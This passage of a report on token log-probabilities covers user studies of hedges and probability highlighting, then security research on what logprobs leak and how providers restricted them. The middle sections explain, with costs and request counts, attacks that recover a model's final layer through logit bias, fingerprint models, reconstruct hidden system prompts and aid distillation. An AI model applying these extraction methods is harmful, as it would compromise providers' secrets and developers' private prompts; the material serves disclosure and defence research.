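The researchers then recruited 25 people for each of three versions of the full game, which had 50 rounds. Players saw how they had done after each round. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded confident when right and hedged when wrong. The other two versions included five misleading phrases in the first 20 rounds and were calibrated after that. In those five phrases, the overconfident Marvin sounded sure of wrong answers, and the underconfident one hedged right answers.

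| Version | Accuracy, first 20 rounds | Accuracy, last 30 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

With the calibrated Marvin, accuracy averaged 97% over the whole game. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

Players recovered from the underconfident Marvin but never fully recovered from the overconfident one, even after 30 rounds without a misleading phrase. They also became slightly more likely to rely on his hedged answers, although all of those were wrong. A few confident mistakes seem to have made all of his phrases less useful. Designers choosing thresholds therefore have a reason to treat a false "I'm sure" as worse than an unnecessary "I'm not sure".

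The game made learning unusually easy because players found out after every round whether they had decided well, and in the calibrated version the phrases were never wrong. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant about a drug or a contract may never learn whether the answer was right. The researchers also dropped the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't taking the task seriously, but this may have excluded some who tried and didn't learn.

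The same phrase can also have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening words of the AI's answers, and decided whether to rely on them. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used confident wording on translated exam questions. They multiplied the two rates to estimate what they call overreliance risk:

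| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when confidently worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The study did not observe anyone accepting a wrong answer, so the product relies on the assumption that people would treat GPT-4o's confident mistakes on exam questions the same way as confident openings to trivia answers. The product also covers only confidently worded answers. GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so the share of all Japanese answers that are wrong, confident and accepted would be much lower than 11.7%.

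The reliance rates are stronger evidence because the same people answered in both languages. They relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in everyday Japanese and so less of a warning. A provider that tests its hedges in English and then translates them could give Japanese users too weak a warning.

### Coloured phrases

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) also coloured text, but by factuality, meaning how well each part of an answer agreed with a source document that participants could read alongside it. Green meant close agreement and red meant little or none. They ran two experiments with 208 IBM employees, 104 in each. Participants rated a plain version of an answer first and then six marked versions. The marks applied to either terms or phrases, and they coloured everything, coloured only the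 doubtful parts or added numerical scores.

People liked best the version that coloured every phrase. The table compares its ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, with those of the plain text:

| | Plain text | Every phrase coloured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, experiment 1 | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Trust, experiment 2 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, experiment 1 | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, experiment 2 | 4.81 | 5.03 |

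Trust rose significantly in both experiments, but ease of checking rose significantly only in the first. The second experiment had longer answers, with more marks in some versions, and colouring individual terms made checking seem harder than with plain text.

These results are opinions about a display, and the experiments didn't test whether anyone found more errors. The order of the versions may also have improved people's opinions of the colours, because everyone had already read the answer and the source before seeing any marks, which would make checking feel easier.

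It is unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. The answer's wording was identical in every version, and about half of its content was wrong in the first experiment, so it would be a mistake to trust the text more because it was coloured. But participants were asked how much they trusted the AI system, and a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Average trust also stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so participants hardly seem to have been misled.

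Do and colleagues argue that the colours helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. People who had first judged the answer accurate trusted it less after seeing the colours, and people who had judged it inaccurate trusted it more. The colours may not explain all of this change, because people who give unusually high or low ratings at first tend to give more moderate ones later. Only 17 of the 104 people in the first experiment, and 13 in the second, had judged the answer accurate.

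The colours were also more reliable than a deployed assistant's would be. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they computed them by comparing the altered answer with a correct original, which an assistant wouldn't have. Shaded words increased agreement with wrong medical answers, so a designer shouldn't treat higher trust as a success without also measuring which answers people accept.

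### Guided checking

*U-Lens* goes further than colouring by showing a card when a user clicks on a marked passage. The card explains what might be wrong and recommends a way to check it, such as searching the web or asking another model. The design is based on interviews with 12 people, who said they would look up a doubtful date or name but ask the model to clarify a vague statement. They also wanted to see the most doubtful passages first and the details only on request.

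The software decides what to mark using signals recorded while the model writes, such as token probabilities. A small statistical model converts these signals into an estimate of whether each passage is factually supported. The researchers trained it on 7,059 passages from 150 answers, after another AI model had labelled the passages using web searches. The software also looks for statements that seem to conflict with each other.

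Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested the system. They imagined preparing background material for a teammate and could check only five passages in each of two long answers. For one answer they used *U-Lens*, and for the other they saw a label on each sentence rating its estimated support as low, medium or high. The labels came from the same statistical model as *U-Lens*, so the study mainly compared two ways of presenting similar information.

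| Average result | Sentence labels | *U-Lens* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the task (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. *U-Lens* helped people choose what to check and finish sooner, but the study doesn't show that they got better at judging whether a passage was true. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

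Participants chose the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't simply following instructions. Seventeen of the 18 participants said the cards helped them identify what was in doubt in a passage. One contrasted this with a bare confidence label: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The study changed several features at once, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations, the ranking or the smaller marked passages mattered most.

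The marks were very accurate. Almost every check people made with *U-Lens* was of a passage with a real error, whereas simple measures based on token probabilities raised many more false alarms in the tests on long answers described earlier. But the researchers had chosen answers with a moderate number of errors, and people checked only a handful of passages in each, so the marks may be less accurate in everyday use. The explanations could then lead people to look for problems that aren't there.

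Guided checking also makes it easier to overlook errors the software misses. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. If an unmarked sentence contained a factual error, one said, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another pointed out that checking marked passages is a poor way to understand a text. Focusing on the most doubtful passages makes sense with a limit of five checks, but someone preparing a medical leaflet would need to find every error.

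### What a translation can hide

When an assistant expresses uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure", readers can't tell whether the phrase reflects token probabilities, disagreement between several sampled answers or a habit the model picked up in training. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the software placed hedges at random, but 102 of the 186 people who saw them attributed them to the system's difficulty in answering a particular question.

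Translating confidence into words also discards detail. If a designer set the thresholds at 50% and 80%, answers with 51% and 79% confidence would both begin "I am somewhat sure". An explanation can also add detail that wasn't in the signal. A low token probability doesn't include a reason, so if a card suggests that a location might be wrong, the software had to work that out separately.

More seriously, the translation may be miscalibrated. If a model chooses its own hedges, its training may discourage it from using them. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, which scores answers during post-training to teach the assistant to give the kind people prefer. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The nine language models they tested in 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of answers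 unless asked to. Newer models may hedge more, but the incentive could persist wherever people who rate answers prefer confident ones.

Calculating the signal outside the model avoids this incentive but can introduce other errors. The statistical model in *U-Lens* was trained on one small language model's biographies and explanations of events and science, so its estimates might not hold for legal advice or for a different assistant. Factuality colours depend on the source document, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that faithfully repeats an unreliable source would still get a high score.

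Raw probabilities have these problems too. They can be miscalibrated, and designers still have to decide how to combine probabilities across tokens and where to change colour. Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty. A designer who can check the numbers against thousands of test cases is better placed to interpret them than a user who sees only one answer.

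For chat users, the case for translation is fairly strong but indirect, because none of these experiments compared a translated signal with the raw token probabilities behind it on the same task. A useful next experiment would show one group the token probabilities as colours and another group hedges computed from the same probabilities, then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

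The objection has more force for developers and overseers. They can check whether a phrase like "I'm sure" is well calibrated without seeing how the provider produced it, by collecting the answers that begin with it and counting how many are right. But if the phrase is miscalibrated, they would also need the model's probabilities to find out whether the fault lies in those probabilities or in the rule that turns them into words.

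## Security research on what logprobs give away

Logprobs reveal information about the model that produced them. Researchers have used token probabilities to recover one layer of a commercial model, identify which model an interface is running, and reconstruct instructions a developer meant to keep secret. A competitor could also use them to train a copy more efficiently. Most of these uses need far more than the logprob of each chosen token, so the danger depends on how many probabilities the provider returns and what else its interface allows.

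### The pattern in the scores

Before scoring the possible next tokens, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its final layer then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix:

$$\ell = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, $W$ is the matrix and $\ell$ is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but their hidden vectors contain only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't vary independently.

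A tiny model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\a+b\\2a-b\end{pmatrix}$$

The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Suppose an outsider sees the outputs (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5). Every later output will be a mixture of these two. For example, (2, 2, 4, 2) is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. No matter how many outputs the outsider collects, only two will be independent, so the hidden vector must have two entries.

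The same outputs reveal the matrix $W$, but only up to a reversible transformation that a matching change to $h$ would cancel out. For example, doubling every number in $W$ and halving every number in $h$ leaves the logits unchanged.

Returning logprobs instead of logits doesn't hide the pattern. Each logprob is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all the tokens at that position, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

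### One layer of a commercial model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models. With Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent outputs rose with the number of prompts until it reached about 2,048, the true hidden dimension, and then stopped. The estimates were within one of the true dimension for every model except GPT-2 Small, where the researchers found 757 instead of 768. They concluded that the estimate was lower because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

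Commercial interfaces didn't return full distributions, but many offered a setting called logit bias, with which a developer can raise or lower the score of a particular token, for example to block a word. An outsider who could set biases and see the top few logprobs could work out the rest of the distribution. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
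| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers then deleted the data. After they disclosed the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI, for instance, began returning logprobs calculated before any bias was applied.

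The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version it is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequence of learning the final one. What the attack recovers is not enough to run a copy of gpt-3.5-turbo, though the hidden dimension has some value as a trade secret because it hints at a model's total size.

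### Model signatures

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same leak at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only inflate the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but this estimate of total size is less certain than the estimate of width, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

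The set of outputs that a final layer can produce also works as a signature for the model. In the tiny model above, every output has a third logit equal to the sum of the first two. Outputs from a model with a different matrix would follow a different rule and almost never fit this one. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in training. An output from one version fitted only that version's signature, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it.

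An outsider can use this signature to detect updates. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has changed the final layer. Auditors could use the same test to check which model they are dealing with, or whether a company is secretly selling an open model whose licence forbids it. A matching signature would indicate a licence violation, but a different one wouldn't rule it out, because a company could retrain the model slightly to change its signature.

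Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They argue that a competitor can't improve its own model by learning another model's hidden dimension, and that customers have more reason to trust a provider whose updates they can detect. This is convincing for the final layer, but less so for a side effect of their method, which makes full distributions cheaper to collect. They estimate that once someone has mapped a model's signature, each further distribution takes about 800 requests instead of 20,000, and anyone can reuse the map. They reply that distillation and prompt recovery were already known threats and that their method only makes them more efficient. But if cost is the main thing deterring attackers, a more efficient method weakens that deterrent.

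### A leak without logprobs

Removing logprobs altogether doesn't fully stop the leak if developers can still set logit biases. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits by observing only which token the model produced under different biases, although this took about 15 times as many requests as their best method with logprobs.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered information about the logits that even a complete list of logprobs doesn't contain. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 40 and 38. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Similarly, a calculator that keeps three significant digits can distinguish 99.1 from 99.4 but not 100.1 from 100.4. When software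 adds a bias to a logit, the rounding therefore depends on the logit's size. In one of the paper's examples, the logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, but with one pair of biases the model outputs a different token in each case.

Chen and Gong tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using three widely used programs for running language models. With each program, they recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 prompts, using an average of about 119 requests per prompt. They also recovered the whole final layer (512 × 64 numbers) of a very small model, again up to a transformation, from chosen tokens alone. This took about 1.4 million token choices.

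The practical danger seems low for now. The attack requires logit bias, a model that always picks the top token, and logits that don't change between requests. Chen and Gong ran everything on their own servers and didn't test a commercial service. When they varied how many requests the software processed together, the logits shifted slightly, which could make them unstable for an attacker on a busy service. Providers can also fix the problem by having the software subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias, which removes the shared constant. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference that the attack relied on and changed none of the tokens chosen under 9,216 random biases.

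For the debate about logprobs, the result mainly shows that an interface returning only text can still leak numbers if outsiders can adjust the scores.

### Hidden prompts

Developers often put instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and may want to keep them secret. Token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so they carry traces of these instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared next-token probabilities at later points in the original and altered passages. The most likely tokens soon had almost the same probabilities in both versions, but small differences persisted among the unlikely ones.

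The researchers then trained a model to guess a prompt from a single next-token distribution, using a collection of 2.33 million prompts. The model exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 7B. Many of its other guesses had the right form but the wrong details. For example, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize became one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The guesses were poor unless the model received nearly all of the distribution.

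Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the low-dimensional pattern to compress each distribution, which made it practical to use the distributions from many steps of a reply. The table shows how many prompts to Llama 2 Chat each method recovered exactly:

| Type of prompt | Text of replies only | Distribution at one step | Distributions at 64 steps |
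| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | 21.1% | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversational requests | 1.2% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

Full distributions over many steps reveal more than text does. The result also weakens Finlayson and colleagues' earlier argument that cheaper access to distributions would do little harm, because the same pattern made this stronger attack affordable.

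System prompts, the most likely target, were much harder to recover. On a 0-to-100 measure of token overlap between the guess and the true prompt, the method scored 89 on general instructions but only 38 and 34 on two sets of system prompts. A text-based method scored 25 and 32 on those sets, so the logprobs made almost no difference on the second set. Llama 3 was also harder to attack than Llama 2, which Nazir and colleagues attribute to more robust post-training. They didn't test a current commercial assistant.

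Withholding logprobs wouldn't make prompts safe. *PTP* (2026) describes a model that works backwards from the text of a reply to the prompt, predicting each previous token, and that outperforms earlier methods on measures of token overlap. Developers shouldn't put passwords or private data in a system prompt, even if the interface doesn't return logprobs.

### Training a copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

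A student model trained on a teacher model's text sees one token at each position. The teacher's probabilities also show what else it might have written, so the student can learn from several continuations at once. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this extra information as what the logits reveal about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token reveals. If the teacher always gave one token a probability of 100%, the logits would contain no extra information, and distilling from them would be the same as training on text.

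The most useful measurements of partial lists come from *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), in which Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung trained small student models on web text, with a larger teacher model's probabilities as additional guidance. When they kept only the teacher's top probabilities, and fewer than about 25 per position, the student predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher. If the teacher gives its top two tokens 50% and 20%, a student that treats every other token as impossible learns 71% and 29% and becomes overconfident.

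A simple correction solves most of this problem. The researchers assigned the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. The table shows how much of the full distribution's benefit the student then gained:

| Probabilities per position | Share of the full benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Top 1 | −5% |
| Top 5 | 44% |
| Top 10 | 61% |
| Top 20 | 73% |
| Top 50 | 83% |
| Top 100 | 97% |

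Many commercial interfaces have returned up to 20 logprobs. In this test, 20 logprobs gave nearly three-quarters of the benefit, and the top probability alone gave none.

Even the full benefit was modest. It reduced the student's average loss from 2.81 to 2.75 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 6%. When the researchers trained on ten times as much text, the difference in loss disappeared, although the student with a teacher still scored about one point higher on a set of benchmarks. Partial lists can also help less than these figures suggest. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping the top 128 of 32,768 probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats compared with using them all. That is a much larger increase than the Samsung team found with 100, even without their correction.

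A model can learn a great deal from another model's text alone, without its logprobs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on worked solutions from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to just 3.4%. On harder problems the solutions helped much less, with accuracy of 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full reasoning. A provider worried about copying therefore has at least as much reason to hide the reasoning as the logprobs.

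These experiments don't measure how much logprobs would help someone copy a commercial assistant. The Samsung students learned from ordinary web text, and the Llama student was trained without probabilities. A direct test would train two students on the same replies from a commercial assistant, one with the top 20 logprobs and one without. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that top-20 logprobs make copying somewhat more efficient, but that copying is possible without them.

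### What each level of access exposes

The risks rise unevenly as a provider returns more:

| What the interface returns | Final layer | Hidden prompts | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen token's logprob | Little, unless developers can set biases | Little from one step | Probably almost nothing beyond the text |
| Top 20 logprobs | Little, unless developers can set biases | Little from one step; many steps untested | Perhaps most of the benefit of full distributions |
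| Full distribution | Hidden dimension, and the matrix up to a transformation | Up to 61% of prompts recovered exactly in tests | The full benefit |

The first column depends so much on biases because the pattern in the logits appears only when an outsider can compare more tokens than the hidden vector has entries, and 20 is far below 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions from an interface without logit bias, though Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak similar information.

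A chat window that colours words by probability needs only the chosen token's logprob, and it doesn't let users set logit biases. If it used only five shades of red, it would reveal less than the exact logprob. Security is therefore a weak reason to withhold such a display from chat users, and doubts about whether it helps them matter more.

Developers face a harder trade-off because they need a list of alternatives for some uses, such as comparing the permitted labels in a classification task, and the same list makes distillation more efficient.

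### Defences

Rounding the logprobs protects against very little. Returning only the chosen token is the coarsest rounding possible, and Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits from that when they could set biases. Rounding wouldn't do much against distillation either, because a competitor doesn't need precise figures. The Samsung team also trained students on a rough estimate of the teacher's distribution, based on random draws that covered about 12 different tokens per position. These students did about as well as students trained on the full distribution.

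Legitimate users may need the precision more, because a post-trained model's right and wrong answers may differ only slightly in probability. Logprobs of −0.001 and −0.0001 both become 0.00 when rounded to two decimal places.

Deliberately distorting logprobs has a similar drawback. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would stop their attack but might make models less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits to conceal the hidden dimension. Fang and colleagues train a transformation of the logits that makes them worse for distillation while preserving the teacher's accuracy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes that a provider can alter logits without making the text less fluent, whereas a defence against copying from text has to change the text itself. But a transformation could leave every answer unchanged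 by keeping the same token ranked first, and still distort the probabilities so much that the logprobs become useless for predicting errors.

One of Carlini and colleagues' suggestions avoids most of this damage. A provider can add spurious dimensions to the final layer, with weights too small to noticeably affect predictions, so that the model appears wider than it is. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This hides the model's width but doesn't protect prompts or prevent distillation.

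Limiting logit bias is the most effective defence against the leak of the final layer. Removing the setting also blocks Nazir and colleagues' method of recovering prompts, because outsiders can no longer get the probabilities it needs. But developers would lose a way to control what a model writes, for example to keep its output in a fixed format. A provider could instead offer a list of forbidden tokens, which would cover some of these uses, or refuse requests that combine biases with logprobs. Refusing those requests makes the attack on the final layer about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. Neither restriction affects distillation from an ordinary top-20 list.

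*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes systems that let a provider monitor each user's queries and alter the logits once the pattern looks like an attempt to copy the model. Honest users would get accurate numbers most of the time, but a developer who sends thousands of similar requests might be flagged and not know that the logprobs had changed. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers can often evade such detectors, and that catching someone with many accounts requires pooling users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

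Restricting logprobs to certain customers keeps the numbers accurate for those who receive them. Some providers have withdrawn logprobs since 2025, but a provider could instead reserve top-k lists for developers it has vetted and full distributions for auditors under contract. Vetting can fail, and a rejected competitor can still buy the model's text output. Some audits don't require full distributions or top-k lists. To show how likely a model is to write a particular dangerous reply, the provider could calculate that reply's total logprob and release only that number. The auditor would then have to trust the calculation or check a sample of it on the provider's computers.

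## What providers have offered and withdrawn

Providers have usually offered logprobs to developers but not to chat users, and most of their best current models don't return them. OpenAI and Google publicised the launches but explained little about the later restrictions, so parts of this account rely on error messages that developers posted on the companies' forums.

### OpenAI

When GPT-3 was OpenAI's main model, the company's Playground, a web page for trying out models, had a setting that coloured each token by its probability. This is probably the closest a major provider has itself come to offering token highlighting, although the Playground was mainly for developers.

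OpenAI's first chat models didn't return logprobs, so Spatharioti and colleagues had to use the older GPT-3 for their highlighting experiment. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added logprobs to Chat Completions, an interface through which developers use the chat models, on 15 December 2023. The *Changelog* doesn't list the limits that OpenAI added in 2024 in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI launched a newer interface, Responses, without logprobs in March 2025, which a developer complained about in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* OpenAI later added them.

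The gap in logprob access was bigger for reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer observes that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned logprobs since then, including GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Logprobs partly returned with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, because developers could turn that model's reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for logprobs only when reasoning is set to "none". Requests at any other setting, or to an earlier GPT-5 model, return an error. Both models defaulted to "none", so developers could get logprobs without changing the setting.

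In spring 2026, some of these requests began to fail. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four models and found that all of them still returned the chosen token's logprob. GPT-5.1 could also return the five most probable tokens, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed whenever the request asked for two or more. Another developer later got the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The error was a generic server fault, which suggests a bug more than a policy, since OpenAI's interface has separate messages for features a developer isn't allowed to use. The failure would have stopped a classifier that compares the probabilities of the permitted labels, but not software that colours each word by its own probability.

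### Google

Google offers Gemini to developers through the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Access to logprobs was unreliable even before the official launch. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, one developer reached a daily limit on logprob requests after three calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and another had requests rejected by four models.

Google launched the feature on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. In the guide with the restaurant example, Dong wrote, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." This was an overstatement, because logprobs show which tokens the model might have written but not why it preferred one.

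Besides classification, Dong recommended logprobs for autocomplete and for checking answers based on retrieved documents. The check averages the logprobs of the answer's tokens, and a higher average is supposed to mean that the documents support the answer. Dong compared good retrieval, poor retrieval and no retrieval on a fictional set of documents, and good retrieval scored highest. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the score would catch an unsupported answer, and an average over a long answer may mostly measure fluency, as Bahuguna found.

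About three months later, around 24 October 2025, developers reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the Gemini API had started rejecting logprob requests for the 2.5 models. None of them could find an announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned logprobs, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. One developer, who had used the feature in several projects for almost a year, called it "very, very inconsistent".

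By April 2026, developers using Vertex AI were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had returned logprobs until that day, now rejected the request as unsupported. One added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. That failure was probably temporary or limited to some users, because J_Kvt found in the summer that Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported this and asked whether the lack of support in the newer models was a bug or a decision by Google. By August 2026, someone apparently on Google's staff had replied that the behaviour was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

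The older models are also becoming harder to get. Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026. On 18 September it limited the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had already been using them.

Google also seems to have removed its instructions on log probabilities. Pydantic, a maker of programming tools, links in its documentation to a section on them in Google Cloud's guide to generation settings. The guide's Japanese edition, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer has that section, though it still covers other settings such as temperature.

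### The newest models

Anthropic has never offered logprobs, according to an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Developers can use software written for OpenAI's interface with Claude, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs among the ignored settings, and the logprobs field in the response is always empty. Requesting them produces no error message, so a developer who doesn't check that field might not notice that the logprobs are missing.

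The table shows the position in late 2026:

| Model | Logprobs for developers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably none | Inferred from GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 3 models | None | Forum reply and user reports |
| Gemini 4 models | Probably none | Inferred from Gemini 3 |
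| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | Anthropic's documentation |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 20 per position from some hosts | A host's documentation |

The OpenAI rows follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which still requires developers to leave out logprobs unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers can't get logprobs from either. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, but the same would apply if that model always reasons too.

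There is little evidence on whether Gemini 4 offers logprobs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list many supported features for Gemini 4 Neon, but not logprobs. The list may be incomplete, but if the model does support logprobs, Google reversed its decision on Gemini 3 within a few months.

Claude Fable 5.2 would return no logprobs even if Anthropic adopted OpenAI's rule, because Anthropic doesn't let developers turn its reasoning off.

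Companies that host open-weight models have less reason to withhold logprobs, since anyone can download such a model and read its full token distribution. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* offers the logprobs of up to 20 tokens per position and suggests using them for confidence scores, among other things.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not appear to show token probabilities. The nearest feature was a button that Google added to its chatbot in 2023. It coloured statements according to whether a web search found similar or conflicting content, so the colours did not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

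### Stated and inferred reasons

The 2024 restrictions were a documented response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a reason for the later ones. OpenAI's guides state the rule about reasoning without explaining it, and Google's changelog for December 2025 to October 2026 doesn't mention logprobs.

The closest thing to an official reason concerns Google's newer Interactions API, launched in December 2025. LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why it had no logprob setting, and was told that this was intended. Google had simplified the interface to return only the model's "single best answer" instead of several candidates. That explains the loss of alternative answers, but Google could still return the logprobs of the one answer it provides.

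Outsiders can only infer the other reasons. Preventing distillation is an obvious candidate, since logprobs probably make copying a model more efficient and the providers also hide their models' full reasoning. Preventing the theft of a model's final layer is a less likely reason, because that attack depends on logit bias, and OpenAI's current reference page for Chat Completions, *Create chat completion*, still describes both a logit bias setting and a list of up to 20 logprobs.

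OpenAI may also have decided that logprobs are of little use when a model reasons first, which would fit its rule and the earlier evidence on reasoning models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a developer found in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason, returned no logprobs either. It also doesn't explain Google's decisions. In October 2025, developers could get logprobs for Gemini 2.5 models through Vertex AI but not through the Gemini API, which looks more like a commercial or security decision than a judgement about whether they are useful.

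Another possibility is that providers are removing low-level controls in general. OpenAI's reasoning models reject temperature along with logprobs, Google deprecated its temperature, top-p and top-k settings in July 2026, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the same three settings for Fable 5.2. The purpose may be simplification, but it may also be partly defensive, since Carlini and colleagues warned that an unrestricted temperature setting might leak information too.

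Providers seem most likely to have withdrawn logprobs because they were concerned about distillation and wanted simpler interfaces, but the public record isn't enough to tell how much each reason contributed. The reason matters to developers who want logprobs back, because a provider worried about distillation might return them to vetted customers, while one that considers them useless after a model has reasoned would have no motive to.

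### The case for restoring them

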